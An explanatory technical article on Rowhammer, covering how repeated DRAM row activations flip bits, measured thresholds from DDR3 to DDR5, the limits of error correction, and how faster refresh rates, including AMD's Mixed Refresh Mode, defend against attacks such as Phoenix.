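# Rowhammer defences inside DRAM and how attackers defeated them

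## How DRAM stores data and why repeated activation flips bits

Rowhammer is a fault in dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the main memory of nearly all computers, phones and graphics cards. When a program makes the memory open one row of cells many thousands of times in quick succession, bits can change in nearby rows that the program never touched. Researchers first described the effect in detail in 2014, on DDR3 chips, and attackers soon used it to get past the barriers that keep one program out of another's data. *TRRespass* (Frigo, Vannacci and colleagues, 2020) lists personal computers, cloud servers and mobile phones among the systems compromised this way within about five years. Memory manufacturers responded by building defences into the chips, later standards added commands for the same purpose, and processor designers built rival defences outside the memory. All these defences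 depend on how a DRAM chip stores and renews its data.

### Cells, rows and commands

A DRAM cell stores one bit in a capacitor, which holds electric charge. A transistor acts as a switch between the capacitor and a wire called the bitline. A charged capacitor is usually described as a 1 and an empty one as a 0, though some cells use the opposite convention. The cells form a grid, and those in one row share a second wire, the wordline, which turns all their transistors on or off together. A bank is a large block of rows that share one row buffer, which holds the contents of the open row. Each chip has several banks that work in parallel. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) describes graphics memory in which each bank has between 16,000 and 32,000 rows of one or two kilobytes each.

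The chip acts on commands from the memory controller, a circuit in the processor or GPU. To access data, the controller first sends an activate command with a row number. The voltage on that row's wordline rises, and the switches connect the capacitors to the bitlines. Sense amplifiers at the ends of the bitlines detect the tiny charges and hold the row's contents in the buffer. Activation drains the capacitors, so the amplifiers must also restore their charge. According to *PuDHammer* (2025), this restoration is why a row must stay open for a minimum time. The controller can now send read and write commands, which work on the buffer. Before it can open another row in the same bank, it must send a precharge command, which closes the current row and resets the bitlines. The minimum time between activations in the same bank, called the row cycle time, is between 45 and 50 nanoseconds in most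 current memory.

Capacitors leak charge even when idle, so the controller sends refresh commands at a steady pace, and at each one the chip reads and rewrites a batch of rows. *PRACtical* (2025) describes the usual DDR5 arrangement, in which the chip is divided into 8,192 groups and each command refreshes one group. DDR5 commands are 3.9 microseconds apart, so refreshing all the groups takes 32 milliseconds, a period called the refresh window. In DDR4 the interval is 7.8 microseconds, as Jattke, Wipfli and colleagues note in *ZenHammer* (2024), and the refresh window is 64 milliseconds. Activating a row also restores its charge, so hammering leaves the hammered row itself intact.

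A program cannot send these commands directly. It reads and writes addresses, and the processor serves many of those requests from its caches. The controller translates the rest into activations, reads, writes and precharges. Consecutive reads from the same row need only one activation while the row stays open. To activate a row repeatedly, a program must therefore make requests that get past the caches and force the bank to switch between rows.

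### How an activation disturbs its neighbours

Each time a row opens and closes, a tiny amount of charge moves in the cells beside it. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026), which combines tests of DDR4 chips with simulations of the transistors, traces the main mechanism to charge traps, small defects in the silicon that catch and release electrons. Pairs of cells in adjacent rows share a strip of silicon. When the wordline of one cell opens, traps near it capture electrons. When it closes, the traps release them, and some drift into the capacitor of the other cell, the victim. Electrons carry negative charge, so the voltage there falls, and after enough repetitions a 1 becomes a 0. Another wordline runs along the victim's other side without controlling a cell in that strip. While this wordline is open, its electric field draws electrons out of the victim's capacitor, and some never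 return after it closes. The voltage then rises, and a 0 can become a 1. The layout alternates from cell to cell, so hammering one row has the first effect on half of the cells in the row next to it and the second effect on the other half. The direction of the flips matched this layout completely in all but one of the modules tested, and to 99.7% in that one.

Charge can also leak through capacitive coupling between wordlines. A jump in voltage on one wordline slightly raises the voltage on the next, and the transistors there, which should be off, leak slightly more. The loss from a single activation is harmless by either route, and refreshing the disturbed row reverses any accumulated loss, so bits flip only if enough activations occur between two refreshes of that row. A related effect called RowPress comes from keeping a row open for a long time, and it needs far fewer activations.

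### Aggressors, victims and the Rowhammer threshold

An aggressor row is one that the attacker activates repeatedly, and a victim row is a nearby row whose bits may flip. In single-sided hammering, the aggressor lies on one side of the victim. In double-sided hammering, the attacker alternates between two aggressors, one on each side of the victim. Double-sided hammering is much stronger because the row that opens on one side pulls in electrons just released on the other side. In the simulations of *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance*, with a trap in a favourable place, double-sided hammering needed about 75% fewer activations than single-sided hammering to cause the first flip.

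The Rowhammer threshold is the minimum number of times each of the two rows beside a victim row must be activated to flip a bit in the victim. *Revisiting RowHammer* (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2020) uses this convention, taking double-sided hammering as the worst case. Its most vulnerable chip flipped a bit after 9,600 activations in total, 4,800 of each neighbour, so the chip's threshold is 4,800. Other papers count all activations together, or only those of a single aggressor row. The 139,000 figure from the 2014 research counts a single aggressor, so comparing it directly with 4,800 exaggerates the decline, since part of the difference comes from the change of hammering pattern. For recent DDR5 chips, *From Fleet to Lab* (Taneja and Qureshi, 2026) cites double-sided thresholds between 5,000 and 12,000, so 10,000 is a reasonable round number for estimates.

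### The activation budget

How many activations can an attacker fit between two refreshes of a victim? The upper limit is the refresh window divided by the row cycle time:

- DDR4: 64 ms ÷ 46 ns ≈ 1.4 million activations per bank
- DDR5: 32 ms ÷ 48 ns ≈ 670,000 activations per bank

Refresh slightly reduces the number of possible activations, because a bank cannot open rows for the controller while it refreshes. *MINT* (Qureshi, Qazi and Jaleel, 2024) uses DDR5 timings in which each refresh command occupies 410 of the 3,900 nanoseconds in a refresh interval. The remaining time fits 73 activations, or about 598,000 per refresh window. With slightly different assumptions, *DAPPER* (2025) gives 616,000 and Taneja and Qureshi give 620,000. *Scalable and Secure Row-Swap* (2022) gives 1.36 million for a 64-millisecond window.

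At a threshold of 10,000, double-sided hammering of one victim takes 20,000 activations. A DDR4 bank can perform these in 0.92 milliseconds, or 1.4% of the refresh window. DDR5 takes 0.96 milliseconds, or 3% of its shorter window. At full speed, an attacker could hammer about 69 victims one after another in a single DDR4 window, or 33 in DDR5. Real programs do not always reach full speed, but even a much slower program can exceed the 20,000 activations needed for one victim.

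### The four families of DRAM

The same cell is used in four families of memory. DDR, now in its fifth generation, is used in desktop computers and servers. LPDDR is a low-power variant for phones and tablets, and also for thin laptops and cars, according to *DDR vs. LPDDR vs. HBM Wiki* (Nenni, 2025). GDDR sacrifices other qualities for the high data rates that graphics processors need. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) stacks several DRAM dies and is used in graphics, networking and high-performance computing, according to SK hynix's *Diversification of DRAM Application and Memory Hierarchy* (2020). Nvidia uses GDDR in both consumer and server GPUs, but HBM only in server models such as the A100 and H100, according to Lin and colleagues.

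One machine may contain more than one family of DRAM. Nvidia's Vera Rubin system for AI has LPDDR5X beside its central processors and about 288 gigabytes of HBM4 on each GPU, according to Itdaily's *Nvidia announces Vera Rubin (again)*. JEDEC, the industry body that sets DRAM standards, published the HBM4 standard in April 2025. The families differ in packaging, width and timing, but Lin and colleagues point out that their chips are organised into banks and rows in much the same way, so nothing in the basic design gives a reason to expect any of them to be immune to Rowhammer.

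### Error correction and its limits

Many servers store extra check bits beside the data so that the controller can repair errors. The common type of code is SECDED, for single-error correction and double-error detection, and a typical version adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data. A miniature with four data bits shows the principle. To store the data 1011, the code writes this word:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
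|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | check | check | data | check | data | data | data | check |
| Value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bit in position 1 makes the number of 1s in positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 even. The bit in position 2 does this for positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, the bit in position 4 for positions 4 to 7, and the last bit for the whole word.

If the bit in position 6 flips, the groups of check bits 2 and 4 each have an odd number of 1s, and 2 + 4 = 6 gives the position of the error. The whole word also has an odd number of 1s, which fits a single error, so the circuit flips the bit back. If positions 3 and 6 both flip, the groups of check bits 1 and 4 are odd and point to position 5, where there is no error. But the whole word is even, so the circuit detects that two bits have changed and reports an error. If positions 3, 6 and 7 flip, the whole word is odd, and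 so is the group of check bit 2, but no other group. A single error in position 2 would give the same result, so the circuit flips that bit. The word becomes all zeros, and the program receives 0000 instead of 1011 without warning.

Rowhammer can flip three bits in one word, which random faults seldom do, because each activation further disturbs a whole row of cells. Kim, Baek and colleagues (2025) warn in *SoK*, a survey of 48 hardware defences, that the flips may come in bursts too large even for strong error-correcting codes. Some chips also have on-die ECC, which corrects single-bit errors inside the DRAM before the data leave the chip.

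### The attacker and the target

The attacker in this research is usually a program with ordinary user rights that shares memory chips with its victim. In *Randomized Line-to-Row Mapping for Low-Overhead Rowhammer Mitigations* (2023), it tries to flip bits in another program's data, or in the page tables where the operating system records which memory each program may use. The attacker has no physical access to the machine. Qureshi and colleagues also assume that the attacker can request any addresses in any order and knows everything about how the defence works except the outcomes of its random choices. Such sharing is common because cloud providers run several customers on one server, browsers execute scripts from strangers, and a GPU can serve several users in turn.

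A neural network's weights, the numbers fixed by training, are an attractive target because changing one bit can have a large effect. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit floating-point number, in which five bits hold the exponent. Flipping the highest exponent bit turns a weight of 0.5 into 32,768. A value that large can dominate a calculation, and Lin and colleagues cut the accuracy of image-recognition models by more than half with one flip. Weights also stay in memory while a model answers many requests, and refresh does not correct a flipped bit because it rewrites whatever value the cell now holds.

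### The three jobs of a defence

Some proposed defences limit how quickly an aggressor row can be activated, or move its data elsewhere. Most instead rely on preventive refreshes, which are extra refreshes of the rows around a suspected aggressor before their bits flip. To use them, a defence must do three things.

A defence inside DRAM must detect aggressor rows, and it uses a tracker to do so. The activation budget determines how many rows the tracker may have to record. At most 139 rows of a bank can receive 10,000 activations each in one DDR4 refresh window, but at a threshold of 1,000 the maximum rises to 1,391. Qureshi and colleagues estimate that a DRAM chip has room for a tracker of only a few bytes per bank.

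A defence must find the aggressor's neighbours, which takes more than adding one to and subtracting one from its row number, because manufacturers rearrange rows inside the chip and keep the arrangement confidential. In one maker's LPDDR4 chips, Kim, Patel and colleagues found signs that consecutive row numbers shared a wordline in pairs. For example, hammering row 2 would flip no bits in row 3, which shares its wordline, but would flip about equally many in each of rows 0, 1, 4 and 5. A defence in the memory controller normally doesn't know the arrangement, but the chip's own circuits can use it.

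A defence must also find time for the preventive refreshes. This is easier for the memory controller, which decides when to send commands and can delay a program's requests. A DRAM chip has to respond within fixed times and cannot make the controller wait unless the standard provides a signal for doing so. It has to fit preventive refreshes into the time allowed for each ordinary refresh command, which is about 410 nanoseconds. Qureshi and colleagues assume that a DDR5 chip can refresh the neighbours of one aggressor row per command. An attacker can make up to 73 activations between refresh commands and spread them over enough rows that the tracker has trouble following them.

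## How few activations are needed, from DDR3 to DDR5

A defence configured for a Rowhammer threshold of 10,000 activations fails on a chip that flips bits after 5,000. One configured for 1,000 uses time and energy on unneeded refreshes. Designers therefore want to know the lowest threshold among the chips they protect, but it is hard to measure.

### The studies of 2014 and 2020

Kim, Daly and colleagues published the first large survey, *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, in 2014. They tested 129 DDR3 modules, the small circuit boards that carry memory chips, and found bit flips in 110. In the most vulnerable module, bits began to flip after about 139,000 activations of one aggressor row.

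Six years later, Kim, Patel and colleagues tested 1,580 chips (408 DDR3, 652 DDR4 and 520 LPDDR4) with double-sided hammering. From older to newer manufacturing processes, the lowest threshold fell from 69,200 to 22,400 in DDR3, from 17,500 to 10,000 in DDR4 and from 16,800 to 4,800 in LPDDR4. The 4,800 figure comes from the low-power memory used in phones, though later papers often quote it for DRAM in general. The lowest threshold for DDR4, which is used in desktop computers and servers, was about twice as high.

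By this consistent count, the lowest threshold fell by a factor of 14 between the older DDR3 chips and the newer LPDDR4 chips. Kim, Baek and colleagues put the decline over a decade at more than 40-fold. That figure is hard to reconcile with these two studies. Even dividing 139,000 by 4,800, which mixes two ways of counting, gives only a 29-fold decline.

### How researchers measure a threshold

It is hard to measure how few activations flip a bit on an ordinary computer, because the memory controller keeps sending refresh commands, which restore the victim row and let the chip's own defences operate. Frigo and colleagues hammered 42 DDR4 modules with the standard patterns and saw no flips. When they turned refresh off in their tests of DDR4 and LPDDR4 chips, bits flipped after as few as 45,000 activations.

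Researchers therefore replace the memory controller with a test board built around an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured. The board sends exactly the commands they choose, when they choose. *A Modern Large-Scale Memory Characterization Laboratory* (2026) describes DRAM Bender, an open-source system of this kind that many Rowhammer studies use. Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues used it in *Variable Read Disturbance* (2025) to test 160 DDR4 chips and four HBM2 chips. Heater pads pressed against the DDR4 chips kept them within half a degree of a chosen temperature.

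The researchers first had to remove anything that could hide a flip or cause one by other means. They turned off refresh, which disabled every known defence inside the chips. They kept each test within one refresh window because manufacturers guarantee that no cell loses its data through ordinary leakage in that time. They checked that the DDR4 chips had no on-die ECC and switched off error correction in the HBM2 chips. They also worked out the physical order of the rows so that the two aggressors lay on either side of the victim.

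The data stored in the rows matter too, because a test that fills the victim row with a single value misses the cells that flip only from the opposite value. Olgun and colleagues filled the victim row with all zeros, all ones or one of two alternating patterns of zeros and ones, and filled the aggressor rows with the opposite values.

To find the threshold, they first averaged ten quick measurements of a row to get a guess. They then hammered the row with counts from half the guess to three times the guess, in steps of 1% of the guess. For a guess of 10,000, they would activate each aggressor 5,000 times, then 5,100, then 5,200, and so on. Before each attempt, they wrote fresh data to the rows so that disturbance did not carry over. They took the first count that produced a flip as the result of that measurement.

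Hammering every row at one high count and picking those with the most flips would be quicker than measuring each row's threshold, but it could miss some of the rows with the lowest thresholds. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* reports that in double-sided hammering, flips from 0 to 1 start at lower counts, but flips from 1 to 0 become more numerous as hammering continues. A row with few flips at a high count may therefore still be among the first to fail.

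### Why DDR5 modules were hard to measure

Desktop processors have no setting that stops refresh. *mFIT* (Cojocar and colleagues, 2021) describes a cheap way to block it on DDR4, using a small board between the memory module and its slot to corrupt the refresh commands. DDR4 commands carry a parity bit, a simple error check, so the chips discarded the corrupted ones.

DDR5 has no such parity signal. Each module has two independent halves that share 288 pins, which leaves fewer wires for the commands to each half. Without the parity signal, a DDR5 chip tries to carry out a corrupted command instead of discarding it. Many commands also take two clock cycles, so forcing one wire to a fixed voltage changes two bits.

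In *REFault*, Gloor, Jattke and Razavi found a way to turn refresh commands into nearly harmless ones. Their board holds one command wire at a high voltage during the test, which changes every refresh into a precharge. The standard permits a precharge even when the bank has no open row. The parts for the board and its control electronics cost about $144.

The same wire also carries part of the row number, so during the test the controller could reach only rows with a 1 in a certain address bit. The two neighbours of any victim differ in that bit, which would normally rule out double-sided hammering. However, two of the three major manufacturers rearrange rows inside their chips in a way that makes it possible. The controller's row 15 lies in physical position 9, so hammering rows 7 and 15 disturbs row 8 from both sides.

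The researchers hammered with refresh off for 10 milliseconds at a time, well within DDR5's refresh window. They started at 40,000 activations of each aggressor row and reduced the count until a row had no bit flips in three attempts. The computer often crashed, and only 33% to 41% of attempts succeeded. Testing 128 rows of one module took about 54 hours.

The lowest threshold was 16,000 activations in both the Samsung module and the Micron module. Only single-sided hammering was possible on a module from the third manufacturer, and no bits flipped at up to 90,000 activations. Gloor and colleagues conclude that DDR5 cells are no more resistant than DDR4 cells, and that DDR5 modules are more resistant because they have better defences.

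The comparison with DDR4 supports that conclusion, but two modules made in 2022 cannot establish the lowest threshold for all DDR5. On-die ECC may also have repaired the earliest flips before the test could detect them. Taneja and Qureshi cite a range of 5,000 to 12,000 for DDR5, which is entirely below 16,000. Lin and colleagues measured about 12,300 on a graphics card with GDDR6.

### Measured, claimed and assumed thresholds

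Some widely used figures do not come from measurements. Memory modules carry a small chip that stores the settings the processor needs to operate them. In one field, the manufacturer states how many activations a row can withstand, by entering a number, "untested" or "unlimited". Most of the 42 DDR4 modules in Frigo and colleagues' study were listed as "unlimited", yet the team eventually flipped bits in 13 of them.

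Other researchers may assume thresholds that are too low. *RowHammer Vulnerability Counter (RVC)* (2026) gives about 500 activations for the latest DDR5 chips, but describes the figure as speculation. Olgun and colleagues simulated future systems with thresholds of 1,024 and 128. Taneja and Qureshi chose 3,000 as the main design target for their defence. They cite a report from Microsoft that the DRAM industry does not expect thresholds to fall below a few thousand. The industry could be wrong, but defences designed for thresholds of a few hundred may never be needed.

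| Memory | Year | Lowest threshold | Activations counted | Basis and source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3 | 2014 | 139,000 | One aggressor | Measured; Kim, Daly and colleagues |
| DDR3 | 2020 | 22,400 | Each of two aggressors | Measured; Kim, Patel and colleagues |
| DDR4 | 2020 | 10,000 | Each of two aggressors | Measured; Kim, Patel and colleagues |
| LPDDR4 | 2020 | 4,800 | Each of two aggressors | Measured; Kim, Patel and colleagues |
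| DDR5 | 2025 | 16,000 | Each of two aggressors | Measured on two modules; Gloor and colleagues |
| DDR5 | 2026 | 5,000 | Each of two aggressors | Low end of a cited range; Taneja and Qureshi |
| DDR4 | 2020 | "Unlimited" | Activations a row can bear | **Vendor claim**; reported by Frigo and colleagues |
| DDR5 | 2026 | About 500 | Activations of neighbouring rows | **Speculation**; *RowHammer Vulnerability Counter (RVC)* |
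| DDR5 | 2026 | 3,000 | Each of two aggressors | **Assumed in simulation**; Taneja and Qureshi |
| DDR5 | 2025 | 1,024 and 128 | Each of two aggressors | **Assumed in simulation**; Olgun and colleagues |

The counting method also affects how a designer configures a defence. A victim row accumulates disturbance from both neighbours. *PVAC* (2026), which proposes counting disturbances separately for each victim row, points out that a defence counting activations per aggressor must therefore set its limit below the total the victim can tolerate.

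### Variation between rows and over time

The activation count quoted for a chip describes only its weakest known row. In the DDR5 modules that Gloor and colleagues tested, the average row needed 21,000 or 22,000 activations of each aggressor, about a third more than the weakest. They tested only 128 rows per module, out of many thousands in each bank, so a wider search could find a weaker row.

The threshold of a single row also changes from one measurement to the next. Olgun and colleagues chose one vulnerable row in each DDR4 module and HBM2 chip and measured its threshold 100,000 times under unchanged conditions. Consecutive results usually differed, and they scattered around an average without any repeating pattern, so earlier results did not help predict the next one. In one row, the lowest value first appeared after 16,926 measurements, and in another only after 94,467.

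The researchers suspect the charge traps that help cause Rowhammer. A trap may hold an electron during one test and be empty during the next, which would change how much charge reaches the victim cell. They have not confirmed this explanation, and doing so would require studying the transistors themselves.

A broader experiment covered 150 rows in each DDR4 chip and 150 in the HBM2 chips, with 1,000 measurements under each combination of data pattern, temperature and row-open time. Every row's threshold varied under at least one combination. In a typical row, the threshold ranged from 1,740 to 2,040 activations. In the most variable row, it ranged from 3,242 to 11,498, a factor of 3.5. Some of these tests kept rows open for much longer than usual, which lowers the number of activations needed, so these counts are not comparable with those in the table.

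For the median row, a single measurement had only a 0.2% chance of finding the lowest of the 1,000 values, and even 500 measurements had only a 75.3% chance. The error is usually small. One measurement of a median row was on average 5% to 8% above the minimum, depending on the manufacturer, but for the worst row the expected result of one measurement was 3.21 times the minimum. The variation was generally greater in denser chips and those made with newer processes.

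Testing under several conditions makes the search even longer. No single data pattern produced the greatest variation in every manufacturer's chips, and raising the temperature also changed the results. Olgun and colleagues estimate that measuring every row in a bank of 256,000 rows once, with four data patterns at three temperatures, takes about 39 minutes. Manufacturers normally spend seconds to minutes testing a chip. Measuring every row in the bank 94,467 times would take about 29 days, even with a threshold of only 1,000 and a single set of conditions.

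### Safety margins and their cost

No practical test can find the true minimum, so a designer must configure the defence for a threshold below the lowest one measured. If the lowest measured value is 4,000 activations, a 10% margin gives a setting of 3,600 and a 50% margin gives 2,000.

A defence set for a lower threshold must do more work, use more storage or both. Taneja and Qureshi calculated the effect for two defences in the memory controller. PARA, which refreshes the neighbours of an activated row with a fixed probability, must act on one activation in 200 at a threshold of 4,000 and one in 100 at 2,000. Graphene, which keeps a table of heavily activated rows, needs 312 entries per bank at 4,000 and 623 at 2,000. A 50% margin therefore doubles PARA's extra refreshes and the size of Graphene's table.

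Olgun and colleagues simulated a DDR5 system running programs that use memory heavily. At a threshold of 128, a 10% margin slowed the system by 5.9% with PARA and 1.0% with Graphene, compared with the same defences without a margin. It caused no slowdown with per-row activation counting or with MINT, a defence inside DRAM that selects suspected aggressors at random. A 50% margin slowed the system by 7.6% with per-row counting, 8.5% with Graphene, 35% with PARA and 45% with MINT. The simulated threshold is far below any measured in the table, so these results illustrate possible slowdowns on future chips, not those on current ones.

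Even a large margin can fail. For the least predictable row, the lowest of 500 measurements had only about a 75% chance of being close enough to the minimum for a 50% margin to cover the difference. Olgun and colleagues therefore recommend against relying on margins alone, and they examined whether error correction could repair the remaining flips.

The researchers measured how many activations it took to flip a bit in each of 50 rows per DDR4 module. They measured each row five times, took the lowest count, and then tested the row 10,000 times with the count set below that minimum by a fixed margin. With a 10% margin, up to five different cells in one row flipped. No two were in the same SECDED-protected word, so the code could have corrected them all. With larger margins, they saw at most one flip in any row.

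Two or more flips could still fall in the same word. If five flips fell at random in a row of 65,536 bits, a particular 72-bit word would have about a 1 in 68,000 chance of containing more errors than SECDED can correct. The code would detect nearly all such cases, but the data would still be lost. Olgun and colleagues caution that millions or billions of measurements might reveal more flips than their 10,000 measurements did, and they do not guarantee that any combination of margin and error correction is safe.

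## Refreshing all rows more often

The simplest defence against Rowhammer is for the memory controller to send refresh commands more often. This shortens the refresh window, leaving an attacker less time to disturb a victim row before its next refresh. It requires no tracker and no knowledge of how rows are arranged inside the chip. On many computers it takes only a new firmware setting, so manufacturers can apply it to machines they have already sold. But the chip must then refresh every row more often, including the great majority that nobody is attacking.

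### How short the window must be

Double-sided hammering takes twice as many activations as the Rowhammer threshold, and each one occupies the bank for a row cycle time. The victim is therefore safe if its next refresh comes before the attacker can finish:

refresh window < 2 × threshold × row cycle time

If the threshold is the number of activations of a single aggressor row, the factor of 2 disappears. In DDR3, 139,000 activations flipped a bit, so with a row cycle time of 50 ns, the refresh window must be shorter than 139,000 × 50 ns, or about 7 ms, which is roughly a ninth of the normal 64 ms.

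Newer chips need far shorter refresh windows. The lowest LPDDR4 threshold is 4,800 activations of each neighbour, which limits the window to 2 × 4,800 × 46 ns, or 0.44 milliseconds. That means refreshing about 145 times as often as DDR4 normally does. The lowest DDR4 threshold, 10,000, limits the window to 0.92 milliseconds, which requires 70 times the normal rate.

In their 2014 study, Kim, Daly and colleagues refreshed DDR3 modules more and more often until the bit flips disappeared. In the most vulnerable modules from the three manufacturers, this happened at refresh intervals of 8.2, 9.8 and 14.7 milliseconds, or 7.8, 6.5 and 4.3 times the normal rate.

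### When refresh takes all the time

A chip cannot serve programs while it carries out an ordinary refresh command. An 8-gigabit DDR4 chip normally receives a command every 7.8 microseconds and takes 350 nanoseconds to carry it out, so refresh occupies 350 ÷ 7,800, or 4.5%, of the time. Doubling the rate raises the share to 9%, and a tenfold rate raises it to 45%. At slightly more than 22 times the normal rate, the share reaches 100%. The chip then refreshes all its rows every 2.87 milliseconds, the time it needs to carry out 8,192 refresh commands without a pause.

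By the condition above, a window of 2.87 milliseconds protects only chips with thresholds above about 31,000. Kim, Patel and colleagues left out the factor of 2, so their calculation requires a window half as long, but they reached nearly the same limit. They concluded that faster refresh cannot work at thresholds below 32,000. The lowest thresholds they measured in newer DDR3, DDR4 and LPDDR4 chips were all below that limit.

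However, the condition is stricter than necessary because refresh commands stop the attacker too. An attacker can hammer only in the time left between them, so the window can be longer by the time that one full round of refresh takes:

refresh window < 2 × threshold × row cycle time + time to refresh all rows

The DDR3 measurements are consistent with this version. The test board spent 1.3 of the 8.2 milliseconds on refresh and activated a row every 55 nanoseconds in the rest. That allows about 125,000 activations, slightly fewer than the 139,000 measured on one bank of a similar module.

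The table applies the corrected condition at full hammering speed. The assumed duration of each refresh command is 160 nanoseconds for the DDR3 modules, 350 for DDR4 and 410 for DDR5.

| Memory and threshold | Time needed to hammer | Time to refresh all rows | Longest safe window | Multiple of normal rate | Share of time spent on refresh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR3, 139,000 of one aggressor | 6.95 ms | 1.31 ms | 8.26 ms | 7.7 | 16% |
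| DDR4, 10,000 of each neighbour | 0.92 ms | 2.87 ms | 3.79 ms | 17 | 76% |
| DDR4, 4,800 of each neighbour | 0.44 ms | 2.87 ms | 3.31 ms | 19 | 87% |
| DDR5, 10,000 of each neighbour | 0.96 ms | 3.36 ms | 4.32 ms | 7.4 | 78% |

In principle, faster refresh can protect even a chip with a threshold of 4,800, but programs could then use the memory only 13% of the time, which is too little to be practical. The DDR3 modules of 2014 already spent between 1.4% and 4.5% of their time on refresh. Kim, Daly and colleagues calculated that shortening the refresh window to 8.2 milliseconds would raise this to between 11% and 35%, which they thought would be too much for most systems. Extra refreshes also use energy.

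Quicker refresh would help, but not enough. *HiRA* (2022) overlaps the refresh of one row with the refresh or activation of another row in the same bank, without changing the chip. In tests on 56 ordinary chips, this cut the time for refreshing two rows by 51.4%. Even if a DDR4 chip could pair all its refreshes this way, it would still have to spend about 60% of its time on refresh at a threshold of 10,000. Denser chips make the problem worse. *HiRA* points out that they need more refresh operations than their predecessors, partly because their cells are closer together and so more vulnerable to Rowhammer.

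These calculations assume that every refresh command arrives on time, but a controller may postpone refresh while it serves programs. In one of the 2014 tests, the controller was constantly busy and delayed refresh commands by about 64 microseconds. The DDR3 standard allows such delays, and ordinary processors commonly use them. Kim, Daly and colleagues believe the slightly longer window explains a jump in bit flips in that test. A guaranteed window must therefore include the longest delay the controller can introduce.

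### Doubled refresh

After the 2014 study, computer makers began raising refresh rates through firmware updates, usually to double the normal rate. This shortened the DDR3 refresh window to 32 milliseconds, but the most vulnerable modules needed a window a quarter as long. An attacker could still activate a row up to about 610,000 times in 32 milliseconds, more than four times the 139,000 activations needed to flip a bit.

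Ordinary programs hammer more slowly, but many were fast enough. Kim, Daly and colleagues ran a simple test program that alternated between two rows on four desktop processors. Three Intel processors made 11.6 to 12.3 million memory accesses per second, and an AMD processor made 6.1 million. If every access opened a row, each row would receive 186,000 to 197,000 activations in 32 milliseconds on the Intel machines, and about 98,000 on the AMD machine. Doubled refresh might therefore have protected the AMD machine from this program, but not the Intel ones.

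It did make bit flips much rarer. The researchers measured how the number of flips changed with the window in one bank of each of three modules, one per manufacturer. They fitted curves in which the number grows with the 6.2th power of the window for one module and the 7.3th power for the other two. By these curves, halving the window removes about 99% of the flips:

| Module from manufacturer | Flips in one bank at 64 ms | Flips in one bank at 32 ms |
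|---|---|---|
| A | 785,000 | 10,500 |
| B | 188,000 | 1,200 |
| C | 12,400 | 80 |

That greatly benefits a computer whose memory fails by accident, but it is less useful against an attacker, who may need only one bit flip in the right place and can search for it.

In 2016, "ANVIL: Software-Based Protection Against Next-Generation Rowhammer Attacks" reported an attack that flipped bits even on a machine with a doubled refresh rate. The attack also defeated another common defence, in which some systems restricted the processor instruction that removes data from the cache. Earlier attackers had used that instruction to make every request reach the DRAM. The new attack instead accessed memory in an order that made the cache discard the data itself.

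Manufacturers still recommended faster refresh. After *ZenHammer* demonstrated Rowhammer attacks on AMD processors in 2024, AMD advised customers to use a higher refresh rate than normal and error-correcting memory. It also recommended turning off postponed refresh to remove one source of delay between refreshes.

### Tripled refresh against Phoenix

In 2025, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google defeated DDR5's built-in defences with an attack called Phoenix. Their paper, *Phoenix* (Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues, 2026), reports bit flips on all 15 DDR5 devices they tested. According to SecurityWeek's *Rowhammer Attack Demonstrated Against DDR5*, the researchers found that tripling the refresh rate stopped the flips but slowed the system by 8.4%.

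The 8.4% loss is much smaller than the time spent on refresh would suggest. Tripling the rate shortens the interval between refresh commands from 3.9 to 1.3 microseconds. Each command takes 410 nanoseconds, so refresh occupies about 32% of the time instead of 11%. Programs slow down less than this because they don't need memory constantly, and the processor can often do other work while it waits. A program that does use memory constantly could lose more than 8.4%.

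Tripling the refresh rate stopped Phoenix, even though the refresh window was still far longer than the safe window. The tripled rate shortens the DDR5 window to 10.7 milliseconds, of which 7.3 are available for activations. An attacker can still make about 152,000 activations in that time, nearly eight times the 20,000 needed at a threshold of 10,000. Even at a threshold of 16,000, the lowest that Gloor and colleagues measured in their two DDR5 modules, an attacker can make almost five times as many activations as needed.

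The protection must therefore depend on more than the shorter window. Phoenix has to stay synchronised with thousands of refresh commands to avoid the chip's target row refresh, and a faster rate changes their schedule. Since the chip makes its preventive refreshes during ordinary refresh commands, sending three times as many may also give it more chances to protect a victim row. Either effect could stop Phoenix, but a different attack adapted to the faster schedule might still work.

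The evidence is also limited, because the team tested only SK hynix modules on an AMD Zen 4 system, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*. Marazzi and colleagues do not consider faster refresh a lasting solution and call for a more principled defence, such as counting activations per row.

### AMD's Mixed Refresh Mode

AMD changed refresh in a different way. It released firmware updates against Phoenix for desktop and laptop computers in September 2025, and the vulnerability database entry *Phoenix* (Vulners, 2025) dates AMD's notice to 15 September. Antipov (2026), in *Безопасность за чужой счёт. AMD замедлила DDR5 ради защиты от гипотетической атаки*, reported on 29 October 2026 that newer firmware had made the protection a default setting on motherboards for Ryzen processors. He cites security bulletin AMD-SB-7048, in which AMD calls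 the setting Mixed Refresh Mode. The exact behaviour still depends on the motherboard maker.

Mixed Refresh Mode lets the controller use several kinds of DDR5 refresh command. The ordinary command refreshes some rows in every bank and takes a time called tRFC1. A finer-grained version refreshes fewer rows, takes a shorter time, tRFC2, and comes twice as often. The controller can also refresh one bank in each group while the others continue to serve programs, which takes a time called tRFCsb. According to Antipov, the mode uses the tRFC2 and tRFCsb timings.

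More frequent refresh commands do not necessarily refresh each row more often. If commands come twice as often but each covers half as many rows, the refresh window stays the same. Antipov gives no refresh rate for the new mode, so we cannot calculate how many activations an attacker could make between refreshes. The mode may help by letting the chip's own defence act more often, but that is conjecture.

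The change has caused trouble for people who tune their memory by hand. Mujtaba's *ASUS Intros New BIOS For Its AM5 800 & 600-Series Motherboards* describes what appears to be the same change on ASUS boards, where the default moved from "Normal" to "Relaxed". Earlier firmware ignored the values users entered for tRFC2 and tRFCsb, but the new firmware enforces them. If they are too short, the chip does not have time to finish a refresh, which may cause failed starts, hardware errors and crashes. ASUS's guide suggests setting tRFC2 to the longer value that worked for tRFC1. Antipov warns that some ready-made speed profiles stored on memory modules may also become unstable.

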